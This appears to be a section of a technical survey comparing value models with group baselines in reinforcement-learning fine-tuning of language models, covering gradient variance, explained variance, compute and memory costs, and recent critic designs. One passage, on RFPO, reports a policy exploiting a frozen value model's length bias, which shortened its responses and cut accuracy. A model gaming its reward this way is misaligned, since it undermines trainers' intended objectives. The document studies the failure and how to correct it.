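Larger groups also have a cost that the table leaves out. With a fixed number of responses $B$ in a batch and $m$ responses per prompt, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, write the covariance of the batch gradient as

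$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b .$$

$\Sigma_w$ is the noise within prompts. $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and no baseline changes it. Choi and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, comparing one response from each of $B$ prompts with eight responses from each of $B/8$ prompts. Both conditions used the same kind of baseline, taken from separate responses. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients, especially when the prompts came from several domains. In the example, going from 4 to 16 samples saves 0.043. If gradients were otherwise the same size, a between-prompt part about 2% as large as the within-prompt part would cancel that saving.

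A value model can avoid the trade-off by working with one response per prompt. The critic-free alternative is then often a batch average, which leaves 0.25, so the value model does better at the first token if its error is below 0.09. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) reports results from this approach in a 35-billion-parameter model with rewards of −1 and +1. The value model's prediction from the prompt alone tracked the average reward of separately sampled responses. Among failed responses longer than 20,000 tokens, all with a reward of −1, the average advantage stayed near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. *S3AC* notes that when each prompt has a group of responses, the group mean already makes this correction for difficulty.

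These variances are all per response. Averaging over a batch reduces them, which helps explain why Wei and colleagues found that value models' advantage tends to shrink as batches grow.

### Explained variance over a mixed batch

The usual summary of a value model's accuracy is its explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)} .$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than a constant, and a negative value means worse than a constant. Venkatraman and colleagues computed it over each batch of value-training data and found that value models with a privileged input scored higher than ordinary ones in every environment. The improvement in explained variance went with the improvement in the policy's final reward, and both were smallest on a mixture of reasoning puzzles with groups of eight and largest on Sudoku.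 Explained variance is therefore informative, but because a batch mixes many prompts, a value model can score well without using the response.

In the example, a value model that knows each prompt's success rate and nothing else leaves 0.16 out of 0.25, for an explained variance of 36%. It gives every token in a response the same advantage. The trainer would have paid for a second network and received a group baseline without the sampling error. Measuring against the variance within prompts exposes this:

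| Value model, halfway through the response | EV, mixed batch | EV within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the prompt's success rate | 36% | 0% |
| Predicts perfectly from the prefix | 60% | 37.5% |

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. As training went on, the value model's average prediction for a response became a better predictor of whether the response succeeded, but its predictions varied less within each response. The researchers also sampled many continuations from successive points in the same response. Success rates often jumped from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. The researchers selected their example plots for large jumps, so those plots can't show how common the jumps are. Their scatter plot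 of changes between adjacent points shows the same mismatch, with the predicted changes bunched near zero.

To measure explained variance within prompts, a trainer needs several responses per prompt and the value model's predictions at a given point in each, such as the halfway mark. The calculation adds up the within-prompt variances before dividing:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \operatorname{Var}_x(R - \hat V)}{\sum_x \operatorname{Var}_x(R)} .$$

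Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt works badly because the ratio is undefined when all the responses to a prompt succeed or all fail, and erratic when only one differs. The value model should also make its predictions before it trains on those responses, since afterward it may have partly memorized their rewards.

This score does not count errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. If a value model predicts 0.5 at the start of every response, when the prompts' true success rates are 0.2 and 0.8, the error does not worsen its within-prompt score but adds 0.09 to the noise. Comparing the model's predictions at the bare prompts with the observed success rates reveals such errors. Even the mixed-batch score does not count an error that is constant across the whole batch, because shifting every number by the same amount does not change the variance.

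*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes explained variance over the responses to one prompt and uses its sign to decide whether to apply the value model's baseline to that prompt. The paper shows that explained variance is positive exactly when the variance of $V(s_t)$ exceeds that of the value model's error. This makes zero the break-even point, but the derivation ignores sampling error in the group mean. When that error is included, a value model that gets the prompt averages right breaks even with a leave-one-out baseline at $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ samples per prompt, which is −33% for four samples and −7% for 16. So when groups are small, a slightly negative score is not enough to reject a value model.

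A low positive score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the example, no value model could score above 37.5% halfway through, because the rest depends on tokens the policy hasn't chosen yet. A trainer who sees 10% can't tell how much the value model could improve without knowing whether the maximum is 12% or 60%.

The mixed-batch score also depends on the choice of prompts. Shen and colleagues favour prompts that the policy solves about half the time, so the prompts differ less in difficulty. This can lower a value model's mixed-batch score even when the model has not become less accurate.

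### A pilot that needs no value model

Sampling can directly measure the most noise a value model can remove. Li, Yan and colleagues estimate the value of a prefix by having the policy continue from it several times and averaging the rewards. VinePPO uses such estimates for training, but a trainer who only wants to know whether a value model could help needs them for just a small sample of prefixes.

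The pilot starts with a random sample of training prompts and several responses to each. The trainer cuts every response at a few points, say a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and samples $n$ continuations from the policy at each cut, with the same temperature and length limit as in training. The share of continuations that succeed, $\hat p_j$, estimates the value of prefix $j$. This share should exclude the original ending, which isn't a random continuation because its length helped determine where the cut fell.

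The quantity of interest is how far the success rates of different prefixes of the same prompt differ at the same cut. Chance alone makes them differ somewhat, so the trainer subtracts the expected sampling noise:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prefix}} = \operatorname{Var}_j(\hat p_j) - \operatorname{mean}_j\!\left[\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n-1}\right].$$

The trainer then averages the result over prompts, keeping any negative values, because dropping them would push the average up. The correction is large. In the example, prefixes halfway through have a true variance of 0.06. The observed variance would average 0.0725 with eight continuations each and 0.11 with two, almost double the true value. *p1* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how much a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a task) affects rewards. The variance between system prompts was larger than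 the variance between sampled responses on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, but smaller on the AIME mathematics problems. Tasks can evidently differ greatly in how much of their variance is chance, so a pilot on one task is a poor guide to another.

A pilot with 100 prompts, four responses per prompt, three cuts per response and eight continuations per cut needs 9,600 continuations. These average half a response each, so the total, including the original responses, is equivalent to about 5,200 full responses, or about ten training steps at 512 responses a step. Repeatedly resampling the prompts and recalculating the estimate gives a margin of error. Running the pilot on a later checkpoint from a previous run, if one exists, is also useful because $V$ depends on the policy, and prefixes may become more or less predictive of the reward as the policy improves.

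Suppose the pilot finds a variance of 0.01 between prefixes at the halfway mark instead of 0.06, and the within-prompt variance is still 0.16. The value model would then improve on groups of 16 only if its squared error were below about 0.021. Even a perfect value model would cut the remaining variance only from 0.171 to 0.15, compared with 0.10 if the variance between prefixes were 0.06.

For a reward model's continuous scores, the sampling noise to subtract is the variance of the scores from one prefix, divided by $n$. With the sentence-level toxicity rewards described earlier, the pilot should use the return-to-go from the cut instead of the final score, so that it measures only what a value model could add to the classifier's running score.

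The pilot estimates how much noise an ideal value model could remove, and a trained one will always remove less. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives a reason why part of the error may persist even when training goes smoothly. It describes a family of decision problems in which computing the value function can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, while an ordinary value model has to produce its estimate in a single pass of fixed depth. These problems are specially constructed, so the result doesn't show that values are that hard to compute in ordinary RLHF tasks. It does help explain the difficulty with Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid can require solving much of the puzzle.

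A privileged input, such as the solved grid, helps with this error. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that information a value model could in principle work out for itself may still help when provided in an easier form. The solved grid follows from the puzzle, so it adds no information for a perfect predictor and doesn't change the ceiling from the pilot.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of the calculations above concern noise in the advantage. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability, $h_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, and this gradient is much larger for some tokens than for others. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed well before language models that the average reward can therefore be a suboptimal baseline, and that even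 the true value function can be a suboptimal critic. In the notation used here, the best baseline for a single decision weights each return by the squared size of its gradient:

$$b^*(s_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_t\rVert^2 G_t \mid s_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_t\rVert^2 \mid s_t\big]} .$$

Any baseline $b$ other than the optimal $b^*$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\lVert h_t\rVert^2 (b-b^*)^2]$ to the variance. Greensmith and colleagues note that the plain average return is a good choice if the size of the gradient is nearly independent of the return.

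In a language model, the true value may not be close to the best baseline, because unlikely tokens have large gradients. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, one with probability 0.9 that leads to success 80% of the time, and one with probability 0.1 that leads to success 30% of the time. The true value is 0.75. Measured on the logits (the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities), the squared gradient is 0.02 for the likely token and 1.62 for the unlikely one, so the best baseline is 0.35. The variance of the gradient is 0.037 with the best baseline, 0.066 with the true value and 0.059 with no baseline, so a perfect value model would make this update noisier than using no baseline. The example is extreme, since the rare token is also the bad one, but it shows that whether the value function is almost the best baseline, as Schulman and colleagues describe it, depends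 on the task.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, apply the idea to language models without a value model. At each token position, they average the returns of the responses in a group, weighting each response by the squared gradients it has accumulated up to that point. Computing real gradients token by token would be far too expensive, so they use the squared gradient on the logits,

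$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)^2 ,$$

which needs only the probabilities from an ordinary forward pass. They report that groups of four then matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens, on reasoning tasks with and without tools.

This baseline is competitive with a value model in the computing resources it uses, but it removes different noise. Apart from sampling error, it depends only on the prompt and the token position, not the response's content, so it does not remove the variance that the prefix explains. Like GRPO's mean, it includes the response's own reward, but with a weight that depends on the token being evaluated, which slightly changes the average update. With groups of four, this bias may not be negligible. A leave-one-out version would avoid it.

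Tokens in the same response are also correlated because they share one reward, so a thousand of them provide far less information than a thousand independent measurements. The variance of the whole update therefore includes cross terms between tokens, which a token-by-token calculation ignores. Greensmith and colleagues bound the effect of such correlations by how quickly the influence of a system's earlier states fades. That bound is of little help for text generation, where the model conditions on the whole prefix until the response ends.

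A trainer can partly correct for gradient size by weighting each squared advantage in the pilot by $\hat w_t$. To also account for the correlations, the trainer has to compute the gradient of each whole response under both baselines, perhaps for only a few layers, and compare how much the gradients vary. The sampled continuations can substitute for an ideal value model in that comparison.

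## Counting the cost of a value model and of its cheaper forms

A value model uses memory and computation, and a trainer can estimate both in advance from the number of parameters and tokens. The extra samples and waiting that a group baseline requires are easier to overlook.

### A ledger for a 7-billion-parameter policy

Suppose the policy, the value model, the reward model and the frozen reference model for the KL penalty each have 7 billion parameters, and training uses 16-bit weights and Adam, the usual optimizer. Each trained parameter then takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes.

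A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token. The policy generates each token ($2N$), recomputes its probability for PPO's ratio ($2N$) and trains on it ($6N$). The two frozen models each run one forward pass on it.

| Model | Memory | Operations per response token |
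|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 112 GB | 10N |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 GB | 2N |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 GB | 2N |
| **Total without a value model** | **140 GB** | **14N** |
| Value model, trained | 112 GB | 8N |
| **Total with a value model** | **252 GB** | **22N** |

The value model adds 80% to the memory and 57% to the computation. The extra memory raises the number of 80 GB GPUs needed from two to four, before counting anything else stored on them. If a verifier replaces the reward model and the trainer drops the KL penalty, as in many reasoning recipes, neither frozen model is needed. The value model then doubles the memory, from 112 to 224 GB, and adds 80% to the computation, from $10N$ to $18N$.

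These percentages depend on the training setup. PPO often trains on each batch several times. With four passes, the work without a value model rises to $32N$, and the value model adds $26N$, or 81%. The memory count also leaves out activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs), the generation software's copy of the policy, and that software's cache. The copy and the cache take up memory with or without a value model, so including them would reduce the value model's share of the total.

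Low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices attached to a frozen model, save the most memory. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, a value adapter needs about 1.1 GB of training state, compared with 112 GB for a full value model. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, Hydra-PPO, which attaches separate policy and value adapters to one frozen model. Most of the extra computation remains, because each adapter still needs its own passes through the full model.

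### From operations to hours

Wall-clock time usually rises less than the operation count. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, timed PPO with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a value model of the same size on eight A100 GPUs. They used a verifier and no KL penalty, so by the ledger the value model should have added 80%. The median step took 582 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
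|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 |
| Recomputing the policy's probabilities | 43 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Computing value predictions | 38 |
| Updating the value model | 151 |

The last two rows come to 189 seconds, so the value model added 48% to the 393 seconds taken by the rest of the step. The increase was below 80% because generation took almost half of those 393 seconds, though it accounts for only a fifth of the policy's operations. Per operation, generation took more than three times as long as the policy update. A model has to write a response one token at a time and read all its weights from memory for each token, so much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

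If generation had taken three times as long and everything else had stayed the same, the value model would have added only 25% to the time per step. To break even on total time, a value model has to reach the target in about 32% fewer steps at the measured speeds, or 20% fewer with the slower generation.

To make the other measurements and operation counts comparable, the next table gives every figure relative to PPO with a separate, trained value model. *ReMax* (2023) removes the value model and uses the reward of one extra response as the baseline, generating that response by always choosing the policy's most likely token. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) replaces the value model with two small ones. The last three rows come from operation counts in *Bringing Value Models Back*, whose method, GenAC, uses a value model that writes out its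 reasoning. VinePPO estimates values by sampling extra continuations.

| Method | Memory, relative to PPO | Time or operations, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax, 7B policy | 46% less | |
| Two small value models | 20% less at peak | about 20 seconds less per step |
| Value read from the policy's own outputs (SAPO) | 24.8% less at peak | 23.1% less time per iteration |
| Frozen value model used as the reward, 4B policy | 29% less at peak | 28% less time per step |
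| GRPO | | 0.6 times the operations |
| GenAC | | 2.1 times the operations |
| VinePPO | | 4.3 times the operations |

ReMax saves close to the value model's share of memory in the ledger, which is 112 of 252 GB, or 44%. The other methods save less memory, partly because peak memory includes activations and caches, and partly because they keep a value model in some form.

The two small value models save little time. Steps took between 780 and 810 seconds, so a saving of 20 seconds is about 2.5%. Generation may have taken most of the step, or the large value model may have trained on other GPUs while the policy was training. In either case, someone whose main constraint is time would gain little from shrinking the value model in that setup.

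### What a group baseline costs

ReMax removes the value model but still needs compute for a baseline. It generates an extra response solely for this purpose, and the policy never trains on it. By the ledger, generating and scoring that response takes $4N$ of compute per token, half as much as a value model, but half of that compute goes to generation, which is slow. If the extra responses doubled the 181 seconds of generation in Li and colleagues' run, they would add nearly as much time as the value model's 189 seconds.

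RLOO and GRPO make better use of their samples because they use every response in a group both to train the policy and to compute the baseline. If the total number of responses is fixed, grouping requires no extra generation, but the batch covers fewer prompts. As the previous section showed, this can make the update noisier.

Choi and colleagues compared the two allocations in full training runs with equal compute budgets, covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. RLOO used two responses per prompt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, used eight and sampled selectively to avoid groups with identical rewards. Average scores on 17 benchmarks were almost equal. With Qwen3-4B, RLOO scored 56.4 and DAPO 56.8, and with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, RLOO scored 48.3 and DAPO 48.0. RLOO's baseline was the reward of one other response, which is about as noisy as a group baseline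 can be, so the wider range of prompts seems to have made up for that noise. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size.

Groups also waste samples on prompts that are too hard or too easy. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. Larger groups reduce this waste but cover even fewer prompts.

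The third cost is waiting time. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group update cannot start until the slowest response to the prompt is finished, which causes long waits when agents' tool calls vary widely in duration. Suppose 90% of responses take one minute and the rest take five. A single response takes 1.4 minutes on average, but a group of eight run in parallel takes 3.3 minutes, because 57% of groups include at least one slow response. This matters mainly in asynchronous training, where the trainer updates the policy as soon as enough responses are ready. A synchronous trainer waits for the slowest response in the whole batch anyway.

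Single-response training does not strictly require a value model. Ruan and colleagues store a running success rate for each prompt and use it as the baseline when the prompt recurs. They multiply the weight of old results by 0.875 with each new version of the policy, so a result loses about half its weight after five versions. The method stores only a few numbers per prompt, but it needs tasks that recur and initial success rates measured in advance. Ruan and colleagues compared it only with an earlier version of itself, using models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, so their results don't show how it compares with a value model.

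A value model saves sampling compute only if the trainer samples fewer responses per prompt. The PPO runs in *Unlocking the Critic* and *Bringing Value Models Back* both used eight responses per prompt, so they trained a value model and still sampled a full group. Matching GRPO's group size makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out this possible saving.

### Upkeep and software

A second trained model needs its own optimizer and checkpoints. To resume a run exactly, the trainer must save at least the full-precision weights and Adam's two moving averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter. That adds 84 GB to each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter setup. The training state usually has to be split across GPUs as well. The value model can either have its own GPUs, which may sit idle during generation, or share the policy's GPUs, perhaps moving to CPU memory when idle.

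Li and colleagues predicted from their parameter count that freezing the value model would save 7.0 GB per GPU, but they measured a saving of 9.4 GB. They attribute the extra 2.4 GB to activations from the value model's backward pass, so a trainer should allow for somewhat more memory than the ledger's totals.

The value model also has its own settings. Li and colleagues gave it a learning rate ten times the policy's and trained it alone for the first 30 steps. *Bringing Value Models Back* had to search for a learning rate at each size of ordinary value model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. By that paper's accounting, training the value model before the policy takes 14% of the total computation for VC-PPO, the 2025 PPO variant introduced earlier.

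Support for value models varies between software libraries. The open-source library verl supports training with or without one, and creates a value model when the user selects GAE as the advantage estimator. The 2026 experiments in *Unlocking the Critic* and *Bringing Value Models Back* both used verl. OpenRLHF's developers built it around PPO, with the option of placing the policy, value, reward and reference models on separate GPUs, and later added estimators that need no value model. Hugging Face's TRL moved its PPO trainer to an experimental package in late 2025 but kept GRPO among its main trainers. A team that relies on TRL's PPO should therefore pin the library version and allow time for maintenance.

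### Designs that change the bill

Most of the extra resources go to training a second model as large as the policy. Several recent designs avoid some or all of that training, usually by predicting less or predicting less often. The next table applies the ledger's rules to a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Design | Extra memory | Extra operations per token | What the prediction is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
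| Same-sized value model | 112 GB | 8N | The text so far, at every token |
| Two value models of 1.7B | 54 GB | 2.4N | The text so far, at every token |
| Value read from the policy's outputs | almost none | almost none | The history, before each turn |
| Linear probe on the policy's internal states | almost none | almost none | The prompt and a separate response |
| Prompt-only predictor | a few GB | one short pass per prompt | The prompt and past results |
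| Frozen same-sized value model | 14 GB | 2N | The text so far, at every token |
| Value model that reasons in text | 112 GB | 28N | The text so far, at each segment |

The $2.4N$ figure holds if each small model trains on half of the responses and makes predictions for all of them. A frozen value model need not add overhead if it replaces the reward model.

### Smaller value models

RLHF has long used value models smaller than the policy. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter value model. Liu and colleagues tested how small the value model can be in mathematical reasoning. A 0.6-billion-parameter value model usefully guided an 8-billion-parameter policy, but PPO with a value model the same size as the policy did better. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter value model failed to provide guidance, but a 4-billion-parameter one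 worked.

Averaging two small value models barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore split the responses to each prompt evenly between the two models. Both still trained on every problem, but they now disagreed more often. With this split, two models of 1.7 billion parameters could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Using more than two models brought no comparable gain.

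The full method, AsyPPO, also uses the disagreement between the two value models' predictions. It skips the policy update at the 20% of positions where the predictions are closest, on the theory that little is left to learn there. PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across more tokens. AsyPPO withholds this bonus at the 20% of positions where the predictions differ most. With two 4-billion-parameter value models, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO.

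In separate tests, each of AsyPPO's two extra rules improved accuracy by about 6 or 7 points. Ordinary PPO had neither rule, so the comparison doesn't show that small value models are better than large ones. AsyPPO saves memory, but it still requires group sampling because it divides each prompt's responses between its value models. In the paper's tests, 32 responses per prompt worked well.

*Bringing Value Models Back* gives another reason to try a smaller model. It trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The average error was similar at every size, although it varied a lot between seeds. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got better policies as they enlarged the value models. Their policy kept changing, and a larger value model may adapt faster, which could explain the difference.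 A trainer could test a small value model on stored responses first, but should confirm the result in a short training run.

### Values read from the policy

The policy already processes every prompt and response, so its own computations may contain most of what a value model needs. Liang and colleagues use them to train agents that alternate between writing a response and receiving an observation from their environment. They reserve two entries in the vocabulary that the policy can never write. Just before each turn, the difference between the scores of these two entries, multiplied by a constant, serves as the predicted value:

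$$V(s) = R_{\max}\,\frac{z_{+}(s) - z_{-}(s)}{\tau_v}.$$

Here $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the two scores, $R_{\max}$ is the scale of the reward and $\tau_v$ sets the scale of the output. The policy computes the scores before it writes the turn, so the prediction is a valid baseline for that turn. GAE then runs over turns instead of tokens, and every token in a turn gets the same advantage. A second prediction, made just after the turn, estimates the value of having written it. This prediction is not used to compute the advantage, but training it improves the shared value representation, and removing it lowered performance.

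Learning to predict values could damage the policy, since both tasks change the same weights. Liang and colleagues found it better to divide the value targets by the reward scale, which was 10 in their experiments. They suspect that fitting large targets would distort the pretrained model's scores. On the household simulation ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, with policies of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, SAPO used one response per task and matched PPO's success rate while beating GRPO's. Its peak memory use was 15% to 36% lower than PPO's, depending on the model. These tasks are divided into turns, but a single long mathematical solution is not, so SAPO would make only one prediction for it, before the first token.

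Choi and colleagues leave the policy's weights unchanged and fit a linear regression on its internal states. The inputs are the average state over the last few prompt tokens, the average state over the last few reasoning tokens, and measures of the policy's uncertainty during generation. If each internal state has 4,096 numbers, as is typical for a 7-billion-parameter model, the regression has only about 8,000 weights.

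A finished response can't be used to predict its own baseline, so the method, called POISE, samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the policy's internal states on the other. The regression is also trained on the other response's reward, so it estimates how hard the prompt is for the policy rather than how good the input response is.

In math training with Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 50.1 on seven benchmarks, against 49.3 for PPO with a full-sized value model. POISE's average fell to 40.7 when Choi and colleagues let each response supply its own baseline. The average was 47.5 with one response per prompt and inputs from the prompt alone. In training across six domains, POISE beat DAPO by 1.4 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.0 with OLMo.

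POISE's lead of 0.8 points over PPO is small, but even if the two had tied, POISE would be preferable because it uses fewer computing resources. POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't remove any of the noise that the prefix explains. PPO's value model could have removed some of that noise, but PPO didn't score higher, which suggests that the value model learned little from the prefixes in these runs.

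### Predictions from the prompt alone

A predictor that reads only the prompt can run before the policy writes a response. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the current policy by a list of earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. A frozen language model with 0.6 billion parameters turns the prompts into vectors, and a small adapter compresses them. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of examples, then estimates the chance that the policy will solve a new prompt. As the policy improves, the trainer updates the list but not the predictor's weights.

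Zhang and colleagues tested V0 and an ordinary value model on three policies during GRPO training. They measured how often each model ranks a prompt the policy solves above one it fails, where 50% is chance. In the first pass through the data, V0 scored 88% to 89% and the ordinary value model scored 64% to 73%. Over all passes, the ordinary model nearly caught up on one of the policies, with 89.8% against V0's 90.4%. V0's main advantage is therefore that it predicts well from the start, while an ordinary value model is still learning.

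V0's predictions set how many responses GRPO samples for each prompt, so that it samples fewer for prompts the policy will almost certainly solve or fail. *V0.5* (2026) combines the same predictor with the rewards of a few responses to form the baseline. Its gradients were smaller and steadier than GRPO's. However, GRPO divides its advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes the size of the gradient, so a smaller gradient does not by itself show that the update is more accurate.

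A predictor that sees only the prompt may lose little accuracy near the start of a response and much more later. Li and colleagues tested their trained value model on unfinished solutions. After 1,024 tokens, 98% of the variation in its predictions came from differences between problems, and it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem only 60% of the time. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked the correct attempt higher 84% of the time. A prompt-only predictor could have replaced most of what the large model contributed in the first thousand tokens, but not later.

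### Frozen value models

Freezing a value model removes its optimizer and its training pass. In *Lean and Mean*, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a value model on existing responses before reinforcement learning begins, then freeze it and use its token-by-token predictions to guide the policy. Their method, DVPO, needs no separate reward model, so it uses the same memory and compute as ordinary RLHF without a value model (140 GB and $14N$). They report 40% less memory and 35% less training time than conventional RLHF, with performance similar to PPO.

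A value depends on which policy will finish the response, but a frozen model that receives only the text can't take this into account. It has to make the same prediction for a strong policy that may recover from an opening as for a weak one that cannot. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that DVPO may fail to distinguish policies that write similar prefixes. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, GPT-5 predicted a policy's success more accurately when it had information about that policy. Given only partial solutions, it predicted an 8-billion-parameter policy's success with a mean squared error of 0.164. Adding the policy's size and average success rate to the instructions reduced the error to 0.129, but a model trained on the policy's own results reached 0.051.

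Li and colleagues freeze a value model from an earlier PPO run and use it as both the baseline and the reward. Their method, RFPO, uses the model's prediction at the last token to estimate whether the response is correct, so it needs no verifier during training and can score unfinished responses. By their count, compute falls from $16N$ to $10N$ per token, excluding generation.

A bad prediction now adds noise and also changes what the policy learns to do. The frozen model gave lower scores to longer responses even when they were equally correct. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

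Li and colleagues fixed this in two steps, using 512 responses with known results. They first estimated how much the score fell with length among responses with the same outcome, and corrected for it. They then used a threshold to turn the corrected score into a reward of 1 or 0, so the policy gained nothing by raising a score further above the threshold. The correction alone wasn't enough. One run without the threshold rose from 21.2% to 29.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, above PPO's peak of 25.0%, but then fell to 16.2%.

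With both steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 training steps, against 41.8% for PPO with a verifier and 40.0% for the starting policy. Neither method had improved the policy much by then, so the near tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Li and colleagues checked RFPO runs that used the threshold, and the value model did not get significantly worse at ranking responses in any of them. It did fail when they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, because almost no responses reached an answer and they no longer resembled the value model's training data.

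Preparing the value model also took a lot of compute, with 800 steps of ordinary PPO and about 560,000 verified responses. Saving 161 seconds on each of 300 later steps does not make up for that, so RFPO is worthwhile mainly for a team that already has a good value model or plans to reuse one many times.

### A value model that reasons in text

*Bringing Value Models Back* uses more compute for the value model. Its method, GenAC, divides each response into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the value model writes around 300 tokens about the partial solution and ends with a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. Its instructions include the policy's size and recent average reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the value model with a reward of $1-(R-\hat V)^2$, where $R$ is the policy's final reward and $\hat V$ is the predicted score scaled to between 0 and 1.

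This model predicted values more accurately than an ordinary one at every size, and its error fell as size increased. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary value model and 12.5% by chance. After 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter policy, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% and GRPO 50.0%, each over three runs. GenAC was run only once, but it scored higher than the best run of either alternative.

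For each token the policy generates, GenAC's value model processes about 3.5 tokens, counting one pass over the response and the text it generates itself. This takes $28N$ operations, compared with $8N$ for PPO's value model, and brings total compute to 2.1 times PPO's. The paper also reports this total as 3.8 times GRPO's, compared with 1.8 times for PPO. Using 10 segments per response instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's total to 2.4 times GRPO's, and keeping all 33 but training the value model on a small sample of its evaluations would reduce it to 2.3 times. These reductions are calculated, and no training runs show how much accuracy the reduced versions would keep.

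Operation counts probably understate the extra time, because the value model now has to generate text too. By the same arithmetic, generation work rises from $2N$ to $9N$ per policy token. The evaluations are short and can run in parallel, so stragglers should delay them less than they delay long responses, but the value model needs generation software and its own cache. It would be safer to time a few complete steps before relying on the factor of 2.1.

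## Short answers scored once: the case for leaving the value model out

In much preference training for chat and summarization, the policy generates a response of tens or hundreds of tokens, and a reward model scores it once, at the end. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that a value model is unnecessary in this setting, and they brought RLOO into RLHF to replace it.

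### Treating a response as one action

Their argument starts with the policy. In the tasks PPO was developed for, an agent usually begins with random weights, and one large, noisy update can undo earlier learning. An RLHF policy has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and its choices are narrow. In a fine-tuned Llama-7B with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of a response, the policy put about 60% of its probability on its top choice and more than 90% on its top 16.

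"Back to Basics" argues that gradients in RLHF are already fairly stable, so reducing their noise does not justify the bias that bootstrapping adds. In support, it reports that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that switching it off did no harm, so the policy was changing slowly between updates.

A policy with few likely choices at each token can still produce very different responses. If it picked its top token 60% of the time, independently at each step, it would write its single most likely 60-token response about once in 20 trillion attempts. The noise in the update depends on how much rewards vary across responses, which cannot be calculated from the token probabilities.

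The last premise concerns the reward. The reward model judges only complete responses, and each new token changes the text in a fully predictable way, so the policy's own sampling is the only source of chance. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as one action taken in answer to the prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem. Lambert notes that many RLHF implementations do the same. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so

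$$(R-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the usual token-by-token update with the same advantage at every token. A value model at $\lambda=1$ replaces $b(x)$ with $V(s_t)$, which leaves the average update unchanged. Treating the response as one action therefore keeps the same objective and loses only the noise reduction from a baseline that depends on the prefix.

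A KL penalty makes a small difference, because treating the response as a single action penalizes each token for the whole response's drift, including drift at earlier tokens. The penalty for earlier drift depends only on the prefix, so it adds noise but no bias, by the same proof as for baselines.

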